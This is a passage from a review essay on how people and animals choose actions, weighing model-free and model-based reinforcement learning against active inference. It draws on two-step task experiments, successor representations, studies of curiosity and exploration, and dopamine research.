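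*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and that a newer version pays planners more. The weak incentive may be one reason people showed a mixture of strategies. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use. This suggests that the weight on planning measured in one task is partly a response to that task, and not a fixed trait of the person.

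*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tests whether people who seem model-free are instead repeating action sequences. After a win, someone might repeat both choices as a unit, whatever screen appears in between, and so look model-free even if they had chosen the sequence by planning. The paper's two experiments separated these possibilities and found signs of both, so action sequences do not account for all apparently model-free choices.

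### Muddled models

The more serious challenge came from Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They suspected that many participants had not understood the task, so they turned it into a story, about magic carpets in one experiment and spaceships in another, and explained every part carefully. Participants then made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of model-free learning. The groups were small (24 and 21 people).

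They also showed how someone who always plans, but with a mistaken model, can appear to use both strategies. Suppose a planner thinks that rare transitions are flukes and learns only half as much from what follows them. With the numbers used in the table, a win after a common transition still favours repeating by 0.10, but a win after a rare one favours switching by only 0.05. Averaged over both kinds of transition, a win makes repeating more attractive by 0.025, and the absence of a win makes it less attractive by the same amount. A standard analysis would attribute this effect to model-free learning, though the planner does none. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, misconceptions could lead people to "muddle up the task model in their minds".

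The opposite mistake, taking someone who isn't planning for a planner, is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that changes in the task's structure alter what each strategy predicts. Suppose pink is rewarded with a fixed probability of 0.8 and blue with 0.2, and that a participant has learned from reward alone to choose left 80 per cent of the time, whatever happened on the last trial. Most wins after common transitions follow a left choice, so the chance of repeating the choice is 0.76. Wins after rare transitions follow left and right equally often, so the chance is only 0.5. After unrewarded trials, the chance is 0.5 for common transitions and 0.76 for rare ones. A planner would show the same pattern. Drifting reward probabilities reduce the problem, and so does the analysis that Gijsen and colleagues used, which looks back over four trials instead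 of one.

These results weaken the claim that ordinary choice blends two systems in measurable proportions, but they don't show that people never learn in a model-free way. Clear instructions give people the model in advance, whereas an animal has to discover it, and habits may be least likely to appear in a task that people understand perfectly.

Even if people were always model-based here, the result would not favour planning as inference over reinforcement learning. After the unlikely win on blue, a model-based reinforcement learner chooses right because 0.675 is more than 0.575. An agent that plans by inference, starting from equal priors, gives right a probability of 0.675 / 1.25, or 0.54, in its first cycle, and later cycles raise this towards 1. Both agents need the transition probabilities to make this switch. Gijsen and colleagues fitted active inference to choices in this task,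 but their active inference agent and the planner in the mixture both had a model of the transitions, and differed in how they learned and valued information.

### Storing where actions lead

Latent learning and quick adjustment to new rewards might not require planning at the moment of choice. In 1993, Dayan described a learner that stores neither values nor single transitions. It stores a successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to be in each state in the future:

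M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′), starting from s ]

Here 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the usual discount factor. If the reward in each state is R(s′), the value of the present state is

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The agent can learn M from a prediction error of the same form as in Q-learning, with visits to a state in place of rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that some behaviour that looks model-based can therefore come from model-free mechanisms. When rewards change, the agent only has to multiply the predictions stored in M by the new rewards, but a change in routes makes those predictions out of date.

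Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference in a 2017 experiment. In a simplified version, start A leads through one room to a box worth 10, and start B leads through another room to a box worth 1. People learn these sequences and prefer A. They then begin in the middle rooms, without seeing A or B again, and discover either that the boxes have swapped contents or that each room now leads to the other box. Both changes make A the worse start.

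After either change, a model-free learner keeps preferring A because it has not been back to A or B to correct their values, while a planner switches to B. A learner with a successor representation still predicts that A leads to the first box. With γ at 1, it values A at 1 if the contents have changed, so it switches to B. If the routes have changed, it still values A at 10 and wrongly chooses it.

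People revised their preferences after both the change in rewards and the change in routes, but more after the change in rewards. Neither a pure planner nor a pure successor representation predicts this pattern, and Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine stored predictions with planning or with replay of past experience. This inference depends on participants having learned both changes equally well, because a planner that had not fully learned the new routes would show the same difference.

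A successor representation also depends on the agent's habits of movement, because it records where the agent usually goes. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, used this to explain an old finding that latent learning depends on how animals explore. In one experiment they cite, rats explored a maze without food before learning to find food there. They learned best if each exploration had ended where the food would later be. Rats that had explored for as long but had been taken out at arbitrary places learned less well, though still better than rats that had not explored.

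Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. The agents learned fastest when exploration had ended at the future goal, and more slowly after random, misdirected or no exploration. Where exploration ended would make no difference to a planner with an accurate table of transitions. However, in the runs where exploration ended at a particular place, the simulations replayed imaginary steps from the goal to itself, to represent the time rats spend confined there. These replays may account for part of the advantage.

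### Habits that store no value

The theories so far treat a habit as a stored value, but everyday habits often seem to have little to do with reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that a habit is only a tendency to repeat what one has done before in the same situation. In a later chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that this view fits older ideas of habit better than model-free reinforcement learning does, because William James and others held that repetition forms habits whether or not the action is rewarded.

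A simple rule of this kind raises the strength H of the chosen action by α(1 − H), while the strengths of the other actions decay. If α is 0.01 and H starts at 0, H reaches 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. H keeps growing with each press after devaluation, as the habit of the simulated active inference rat in the fifth section does, whereas a Q-learner's stored value would fall. Evidence for habits without values would therefore count against model-free learning as a theory of habit, but not against active inference.

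Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) looked for such habits in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the methods before data collection. In most experiments, people choose the better option more often, so value and repetition are correlated. The researchers varied the two independently in one task. In another, they told people how often to make each choice and offered no reward. Over several days of training, options that people had chosen more often became more habitual.

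This kind of habit had little relation to other researchers' measures, such as insensitivity to devaluation and model-free choice in a two-step task. Those measures shared no common factor, and none matched the habits people reported in daily life. If that is right, a finding about "habit" from one task may not carry over to another, and a person with a high model-free weight in the two-step task does not necessarily have strong habits in daily life.

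*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) objects to habits without values, citing an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each for a different outcome. The individual actions seemed habitual, since devaluing an outcome did not affect them, but the rats performed the whole sequence that led to the devalued outcome less often. This is a problem for the view that the sequences, too, are mere repetition. The single actions could still be mere repetition, in which case a rat could make each press out of habit even though its choice of which sequence to begin was goal-directed.

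## Does human curiosity favour active inference?

The experiments in the last section showed that people often use a model, which is consistent with both model-based reinforcement learning and active inference. The two accounts differ more over curiosity. An active inference agent values information for its own sake, so it should sometimes give up reward to learn something. To test whether people do this, researchers have fitted both kinds of model to the same choices. The results depend heavily on which reinforcement learning model they use for comparison.

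### Comparing models of choice

A model of choice gives a probability to every option on every trial. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the options a person actually chose yields the likelihood, L. Researchers adjust the model's free parameters, such as the learning rate, to make L as large as possible. Extra parameters almost always raise L, even if they only fit noise, so most studies add a penalty for them. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are the usual ways to do this:

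AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a person makes 200 choices. Model A has five parameters and gives each choice a probability of 0.60, while model B has nine parameters and gives each choice 0.62. B has the better (lower) AIC, at 209 against 214, but A has the better BIC, at 231 against 239, because the BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily.

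Researchers then compare the models across people. They often report an exceedance probability, which is the probability that one model describes more people than its rivals do. If 15 of 20 people clearly fit model A and the other five clearly fit model B, the exceedance probability for A is about 0.99. It does not measure how much better that model fits. In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (2014), active inference beat a model based on expected utility with an exceedance probability above 0.99, but it explained 81 per cent of the variance and the expected utility model explained 78 per cent.

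A model can describe behaviour better than its rival and still describe it poorly, so careful studies simulate choices from the fitted model and check that they show the same patterns as the real ones. They also fit the models to simulated data to check that the method can identify which model produced it.

### A taste for variety

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested whether people prefer a variety of possible outcomes. They asked 20 people who had fasted for at least three and a half hours to choose between pairs of snack lotteries. Each lottery listed one or more snacks, all equally likely to be drawn. At the end, participants received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

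Suppose someone likes all the snacks equally. A lottery with one snack then has the same expected utility as a lottery with four, so a person who cares only about utility should be indifferent between them. An active inference agent also counts the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 for one snack and ln 4, or 1.39, for four. If it chooses each lottery with probability proportional to e to the power −G, it picks the four-snack lottery 80 per cent of the time.

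Both expected utility and entropy predicted people's choices, even after Schwartenbeck and colleagues allowed for each person's attitude to risk. The model that included entropy had an exceedance probability of 0.99, or 0.92 on the trials designed to have similar expected utilities. Where active inference clearly favoured one option and expected utility did not, people chose as active inference predicted 75 per cent of the time. This figure probably overstates the theory's accuracy, because the researchers selected those trials using models already fitted to the same choices.

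In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their set. They preferred sets with more colours, although the colours earned them nothing.

The colour experiment comes close to the test proposed in the sixth section, in which information has no later use. But entropy always rose with the number of items on the list, so people may have just liked longer lists. Unequal probabilities would separate the two explanations. If one of four snacks had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be only 0.17, so the longer list would have little advantage under active inference.

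Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open and distinguish it from exploration, which aims to reduce uncertainty. The phrase is slightly misleading because chance selected the snack, so a longer list gave the participant no more choice. The rival model was expected utility and the task required no learning, so the experiment did not test reinforcement learning as an account of learning. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (2025) also reports that people seek entropy, but notes that another theory, the maximum occupancy principle, predicts this too.

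### Two things to be curious about

Expected free energy rewards information about hidden states and about a model's parameters, as the third section explained. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, illustrate the difference with a cup of tea. Someone can find out whether the tea has milk in it, which is a hidden state, by looking in the cup, but they have to take a sip to learn what milky tea tastes like, which is a parameter of their model.

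These two kinds of curiosity can favour opposite choices. An agent trying to identify the hidden state prefers observations that depend reliably on it, while an agent trying to learn its model's parameters prefers options whose results it cannot yet predict. If an agent knows that a lever pays out half the time, another press teaches it nothing about the lever. If it has never tried the lever and considers every payout rate equally likely, it still expects a payout half the time, but one press provides 0.19 nats of information about the rate. After 98 presses, half of them successful, another press provides only 0.005 nats.

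The 2019 study used simulations, so it shows what active inference predicts but not whether people behave that way. Experimenters can test its predictions by varying what people know about a lever's payout rate while keeping the expected payout the same.

### Random and directed exploration

Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, in which people favour options they know little about, from random exploration, in which their choices become less consistent. In reinforcement learning, a bonus for uncertain options produces directed exploration, while random exploration comes from a softmax rule, which usually picks the best option but sometimes picks others. Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Robert Wilson and others, and later work by Samuel Gershman, as evidence that people use both.

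Wilson's team had people play games in which they chose repeatedly between two options. The team told them which option to pick for the first several choices, which in some games left them knowing more about one option than the other. People then made either one free choice or six. When they had six choices ahead of them rather than one, they chose the less familiar option more often, and their choices were also more random.

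This is good evidence of directed exploration, but it does not favour active inference over reinforcement learning, because a reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs should also explore more in the longer games. The result is hard to explain with an active inference agent that looks only one step ahead, because its information gain does not depend on how many choices remain, as the third section showed.

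### Curiosity in the two-step task

The first large comparison used the two-step task from the last section. The chances of winning in this task drift, so people have a reason to keep checking options they have neglected. Gijsen and colleagues fitted active inference and the usual mixture of model-free and model-based learning to four published datasets. The table shows the estimated share of people that active inference described better.

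| Dataset | People | By AIC | By BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceships | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Electric shocks (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

Active inference clearly did better on the first two datasets, which came from Feher da Silva and Hare's experiments with thorough instructions. On the other two, the AIC slightly favoured the mixture in most comparisons, while the BIC favoured active inference. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters of active inference did not improve the fit enough. But the BIC penalises extra parameters more than the AIC does, so this would explain the BIC favouring the mixture and the AIC favouring active inference, which is the opposite of what they found. The reason for the disagreement therefore remains unclear.

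Gijsen and colleagues also estimated λ, the sharpness of the preferences, for each person. Suppose their active inference agent can choose between an untried option, with an expected win rate of 0.5, and one tried 98 times. With λ at 0.5, it chooses the untried option unless the familiar one wins more than about 69 per cent of the time. With λ at 10, the threshold is about 51 per cent, and the agent is in effect a Bayesian learner that chooses on reward alone.

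Most fitted values of λ were either below 1 or close to the upper limit of 10. About half of participants had a λ low enough to suggest that they valued information. However, people tend to choose rewarding options more often and so learn more about them, which makes the effects of reward and information hard to separate in this task.

In simulations, active inference captured only part of people's exploration. In the carpet and spaceship experiments, a common transition made people more likely to switch their first choice two or three trials later, whether or not they had won. Some participants said afterwards that they had deliberately visited one screen several times before trying for the other. The mixture did not reproduce this pattern, and active inference produced only a much weaker version, even in simulations based on the participants with low λ.

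How well active inference fitted a person relative to the mixture had more to do with planning than with curiosity. Its advantage correlated at 0.71 and 0.63 with a measure of model-based choice in the carpet and spaceship data. Its correlation with λ was −0.35 and −0.45 by one method, and −0.14 and −0.40 by another. (The correlations are negative because a lower λ means more curiosity.)

The models differed in several ways besides curiosity. The reinforcement learner stored a single number for each option and had no exploration bonus. The active inference agent stored a probability distribution and, in most versions, gradually forgot what it had learned about options it had not chosen. Without that forgetting, it fitted every dataset poorly. Earlier work had found that forgetting improves reinforcement learning models of this task too. When valuing first choices, the reinforcement learner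 counted only the better option on each screen, whereas the active inference agent added up the scores of both.

Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of how the agents learned from the effect of how they chose. A fairer test would give both models the same beliefs and the same forgetting, then add information gain to only one.

### Paying for a tip

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, designed a task in which 25 participants looked for apples in a forest over 120 trials. The apples they collected determined their pay. A safe path always gave six apples. A risky path gave between zero and twelve, and was rich on some trials and poor on others. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out whether the risky path was rich or poor.

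The researchers fitted three models. Active inference had five free parameters, including separate weights for reward, information about the hidden state and information about the reward probabilities. The basic model-free learner had two and the basic model-based learner had three. Active inference had the best BIC, and its predictions closely followed people's choices over the trials. Participants usually paid the ranger, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of the exploratory tendency that active inference captures.

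But paying the ranger also earns more apples. The risky path gives 9.6 apples on average when it is generous and 2.4 when it is poor, so without the tip both paths are worth 6 on average. With the tip, a participant can take the risky path on generous trials and the safe path on the others, which earns 7.8 apples on average, or 6.8 after paying. Someone who knew these averages and cared only about apples would pay every time.

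Choices that give up apples are better evidence of curiosity. Even when people knew that the risky path was poor, they often took it in early trials, which is consistent with wanting to learn its payouts. They still took it occasionally towards the end, giving up an average of 3.6 apples. The active inference model did not capture these late choices, perhaps because people had forgotten the payouts and wanted to check them again.

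The separate weights also make the model's success weaker evidence for active inference in particular, which normally fixes the weight of information gain at 1. A model that estimates a weight for each kind of information from the data predicts the same choices as a reward maximiser with two adjustable information bonuses.

A reviewer of an earlier version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, objected that beating a model-free learner would not be strong evidence for active inference. The researchers responded by adding the model-based rival and a check that their method could distinguish the three models. They also conceded that one could design a better reinforcement learner with a similar exploration strategy, but they did not test one.

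### Expected free energy in the electrodes

Zhang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the task and compared it with the quantities in their model. When participants decided whether to ask the ranger, expected free energy correlated with estimated activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. The value of information about the hidden state correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

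When participants chose a path, activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus correlated with expected free energy and with the value of learning the payouts. Activity in this region also correlated with expected reward. Expected free energy includes expected reward by definition, so activity that tracked only reward would correlate with both. Zhang and colleagues report stronger correlations for expected free energy, but they did not test whether reward plus a different exploration bonus would fit the activity equally well.

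The locations are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from scalp recordings, using an average head model instead of a scan of each person's head. Some of the regions changed after a reviewer asked them to correct for the number of comparisons, and in their reply they called these results "somewhat unstable". The recordings therefore add little to the behavioural case for active inference.

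### Curious reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners with exploration bonuses were available long before these tests. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), the model that best captured people's choices gave unfamiliar pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones. Yet comparisons with active inference have tended to use simpler learners, such as the basic model-free learner in *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020). *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) lists information gain, the usefulness of knowledge, learning progress and novelty among the possible forms of curiosity.

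Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compared some of these directly. Their 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs below each image. A path of six images led to a goal. Some wrong turns led to traps, and one side branch led into a set of 50 images that followed one another at random. Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each participant could find only one.

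People who had found the 2-franc goal kept searching for something better, and spent as long searching in the last round as in the second. They spent much of this time in the random branch. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal still explored that branch, although they had no financial reason to. Poor memory does not easily explain this, because 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole route to the goal.

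The researchers fitted four reinforcement learners that combined planning with stored values and differed only in their internal reward. One was rewarded for novelty, meaning images it had rarely seen, which is different from the novelty term of expected free energy. Another was rewarded for information gain and a third for surprise. The fourth had no reward beyond the money.

Information gain from the random branch fades as an agent learns that the next image is unpredictable. Novelty lasts much longer, because after 100 visits spread over 50 images, the agent has seen each one only about twice. In all three reward groups, the novelty-seeker was by far the best model for most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty-seeker also best reproduced 43 summary measures of people's behaviour. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) had found a similar advantage for novelty in a network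 without random transitions, though it notes that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

This comparison is stronger than the direct tests of active inference because it changed one part of the model at a time. The researchers also fitted the models to two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. But the best model predicted only just over 40 per cent of choices in the first round and just over 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The model has about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of behaviour, not necessarily a description of how people think.

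None of the four was a full active inference agent, so the experiment did not test the whole theory. It does provide evidence against the idea that people explored here mainly to gain information about a stable world. A defender of active inference could reply that people expect the world to change, so they might always have something to learn from the random branch. To test that reply, researchers would have to fit an active inference agent with this expectation to the same choices.

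Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, apply the same principle to artificial agents. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learner whose exploration bonus depends on how uncertain its estimates are, and keep everything but the exploration term the same. They find that information gain shrinks faster than the remaining uncertainty, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can get permanently stuck on a suboptimal action. In the lever example, after 98 presses the information from a press falls to about a fortieth of its starting value, while the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the payout rate falls only to about a sixth. The two bonuses therefore predict different amounts of late exploration, which an experiment with people could test.

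The largest recent study, *Computational motives and neural signatures distinguish epistemic information seeking from reward seeking* (Cao, 2026), removed reward from the information altogether. Across three experiments, its 702 participants began by sampling each new option several times in a row before moving on, a habit called "streaking" in the abstract. An agent that maximised information one step at a time would be unlikely to do this with levers like the one above, because the first press of a new lever provides 0.19 nats and the second only 0.14. It would move to an untouched lever after every press. People may stay because switching takes effort, or because remembering the results for one option at a time is easier. A model of their curiosity would need to include effort and memory as well as information.

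## What does brain activity show?

Two models can predict the same choices but compute different quantities, so neuroscientists have looked for these quantities in the brain. Their best-known finding is the prediction error of reinforcement learning, which appears in the activity of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

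*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made most of these neurons fire a short burst. The monkeys then learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. After several days of training, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate just when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light.

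One formula accounts for all of these responses:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the future reward the animal predicts at that time. The formula is the prediction error from Q-learning, but it uses the values of successive moments instead of the values of actions. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the errors are as follows.

| Event | Reward | New prediction | Old prediction | Error |
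|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The formula also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

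Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced this learning rule to psychology in the early 1980s to explain behaviour, not the firing of dopamine neurons, so the match is impressive. It was incomplete, however. The neurons also fired the first few times a new object was presented. And to predict when the juice would come, the model needed a separate weight for each moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus over such a period.

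In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts cause learning. They repeated the blocking experiment with rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light. When they triggered a burst as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue. The artificial burst apparently replaced the missing prediction error.

It is less clear what the rats learn from such a burst. In a model-free learner, a positive prediction error raises the stored value of whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which cues. The rats linked the cues to the events that followed, including events with no value, but the cues did not acquire value of their own. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu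 and colleagues, 2017) had already reviewed evidence that these errors contribute to more than the transfer of value. Dopamine may therefore help an animal learn a model of its environment, which both explanations of adaptive behaviour require.

### Learning backwards from the reward

The standard theory is prospective, in that the animal learns what reward to expect after a cue. A more radical challenge comes from a retrospective theory, in which each reward prompts the animal to learn which cues came before it.

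Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited a minute between trials and the other waited ten minutes. Mice with the short wait needed 94 pairings on average before they began licking at the tone, while mice with the long wait needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings with the short wait and 3.6 with the long wait. The waits before licking add up to about 94 minutes in one group and 88 in the other, so both groups learned in about the same total time even though one had about a tenth as many pairings. A comparison of 30-second and 300-second waits gave the same ratio, and mice learning to fear a shock followed a similar rule.

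A prediction-error learner with a fixed learning rate would need the same number of pairings in each group. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a retrospective model in which the amount learned from a reward grows with the time between rewards. The standard model could also reproduce the result, without explaining it, if its learning rate grew with this time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against the error signal itself.

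Other experiments test the direction of learning by adding rewards. Suppose a tone precedes all ten rewards in a session, and the experimenter then adds ten more without the tone. The tone now precedes only half the rewards, so a simple retrospective learner should weaken its link between tone and reward, whether or not another cue precedes the extra rewards. That other cue matters for a prospective learner, because rewards that come without any cue make the animal expect more reward even when there is no tone, so the tone adds less to its prediction.

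Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the response more than announced ones did, as the prospective theory predicts. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every announced reward would then help preserve the link between the original tone and the reward. This could reconcile the retrospective account with the finding, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

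Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that dopamine has another role, setting how fast mice adjust their behaviour directly, without first learning a cue's value. This would still be reinforcement learning, since some of its standard methods learn only a policy. None of these challenges to the prediction-error account is in itself evidence for active inference, which explains dopamine differently.

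### Dopamine as confidence

Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014), in *The anatomy of choice*, set out a theory of decisions in which dopamine signals precision, the agent's confidence that its plans will lead to the outcomes it prefers. In this scheme, the probability of a plan u is proportional to

exp(−γG(u))

where G is the plan's expected free energy and γ now stands for precision instead of the discount factor. If two plans have scores of 1 and 2, an agent with γ at 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with γ at 4 does so 98 per cent of the time. In the 2009 mountain-car simulation, the car gave in to gravity when its precision was too low.

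The agent also infers how confident it should be. In the version that researchers tested with brain imaging, precision is

γ = α / (1 + average G of the plans)

where α is the agent's starting confidence and G is never negative. With α at 8, precision is 2 if the average score is 3, 4 if it is 1, and 8 if it is 0. A cue that promises juice lowers the expected score and so raises precision. Juice that arrives as expected changes little, and missing juice lowers precision. The theory can therefore reproduce the classic dopamine responses.

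*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* tested the idea in 24 people. In each game, they could accept a small offer of up to 35 pence or wait for one of 80 pence. Waiting became riskier as the game went on, because the small offer was more likely to disappear and the large one less likely to arrive. Participants practised for an hour beforehand so they would have little left to learn.

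In the study described in the last section, active inference fitted participants' choices slightly better than expected utility, explaining more of the variance in 21 of the 24 people. People with higher estimated starting confidence tended to wait longer, with a correlation of 0.45. In the scanner, midbrain activity rose and fell with the model's estimate of precision. In one of the two midbrain regions, this relationship remained significant after controlling for expected value and the current offer.

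This is weaker evidence about dopamine than the title suggests. A scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and precision also correlated with activity in visual, parietal and prefrontal areas. The analysis set precision to zero once a game had been decided, so part of the correlation may arise because people paid more attention while they still had a choice. A separate term for trials with a button press would remove only some of that effect.

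The researchers argue that they had no reason to expect reward prediction errors, because participants were not learning. But Schultz's monkeys had also finished learning, and their dopamine neurons still responded when juice was missing. A reinforcement learner with settled values would have computed a prediction error whenever the large offer arrived or the small one disappeared. The analysis included expected value and the current offer but not this error, so it did not compare the two theories of dopamine. Changes in precision, which should resemble the short dopamine bursts, showed no significant relationship with midbrain activity.

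### Two models, one set of choices

A later brain-imaging study, *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, did fit reinforcement learning and active inference to the same choices. Its 75 participants saw one of four pictures on each trial and had to learn whether to press a button. The right response usually won them 10 pence with two of the pictures and usually saved them from losing 10 pence with the other two.

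Across all participants, active inference came fifth of nine models, behind four reinforcement learners with a built-in tendency to press for wins and hold back from losses. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the best reinforcement learner scored 0.270 and active inference 0.224. For the 26 people who finished above chance with every picture, active inference came first, by 0.334 to 0.326. But these people had worked out the task, and the active inference agent started with information the reinforcement learners lacked, that there were four kinds of picture with different rules. The researchers note that one could build a model-based reinforcement learner for the task, but they did not test one.

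Twenty-five participants also had a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, with a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer for the receptors, so less binding can mean more dopamine. People with less binding in part of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain, chose more consistently. Binding correlated with both the active inference model's measure of starting confidence (−0.41) and the reinforcement learning model's consistency parameter (−0.46), so the finding doesn't favour either model. People with fewer receptors also show less binding, so the researchers say a study that lowers dopamine would be needed to establish the cause.

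The two theories do make different predictions, as the PET study sets out.

| | Reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short bursts of dopamine | An error in predicted reward | An update to confidence |
| Steady level of dopamine | The average rate of reward, which affects how vigorously the animal acts | Starting confidence, which affects how consistently it chooses |

A PET scan is far too slow to detect bursts, but recordings from neurons might distinguish the theories. Suppose news improves the average score from 3 to 1, and later news improves it from 1 to 0. If the scores measure only missing reward, the prediction errors are 2 and then 1. With α at 8, precision rises by 2 and then by 4, so the second change is the larger one. However, the inverse of precision changes in exact proportion to the score, so if neurons signalled that instead, the bursts would look just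 like prediction errors.

Changing dopamine artificially would be a better test. If dopamine signals precision, extra dopamine just before a choice should immediately make an animal with nothing left to learn favour the better option more consistently. If dopamine signals only a prediction error, the effect should appear in later choices. Neither the 2014 study nor the PET study included this test. Steinberg's rats showed what they had learned in a later test without stimulation, which fits a teaching signal better than a momentary change in confidence. But dopamine could do both, and the randomness of a reinforcement learner's choices can also change.

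### A network that assumes it will be rewarded

Planning as inference makes its own predictions about the brain, separately from any theory of dopamine. In 2012, Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a network of brain areas that takes reward as given and works out which policy would best explain it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives the calculation as

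p(π | s, r̂) ∝ p(π) Σ p(r̂ | s′) p(s′ | s, a) p(a | s, π)

where r̂ is the assumed reward and the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. Solway and Botvinick assigned each part to brain areas. Policies belonged mainly to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, and reward to the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. Predicted states involved several areas, including the hippocampal region and part of the striatum.

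Researchers modelled planning as inference with a network of simulated neurons that passed probabilities to one another, and compared its activity with recordings from monkeys. Some simulated neurons tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, as neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do. Others tracked the value of one eye movement regardless of the value of the alternative, as neurons in the striatum do. When monkeys solved a maze that took three moves, the prefrontal neurons for all three moves became active at about the same time, before the first move. The network's decisions about the three moves overlapped in time in a similar way.

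Some of this agreement was built into the model, which had separate units for each step of a plan and so was bound to reproduce neurons that respond to a move only at a particular step. The overlap in time was less directly built in, but the model produced other orders of planning in other mazes. It also had no counterpart to neurons in the striatum that respond to combinations of an action and its outcome. Its neurons had to multiply their inputs and approximate logarithms, which Solway and Botvinick called especially speculative.

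They also objected that Friston's 2009 theory has no explicit representation of reward, even though neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex clearly respond to value. The objection is less serious for later active inference agents, which have a preference prior that the brain could represent separately.

The recordings do not favour inference over ordinary value calculation. Friedrich and Lengyel (2016), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons*, built a network that computes values at the time of choice. It also reproduced behaviour and neural recordings, in tasks from simple choices to sequences of decisions. Solway and Botvinick's model makes the more distinctive prediction that some signals will overstate the chance of good outcomes, because the model assumes a reward, while others will remain accurate. If both kinds of signal were found in the same brain during planning, they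 would be harder to explain as ordinary value calculation.

### Replay

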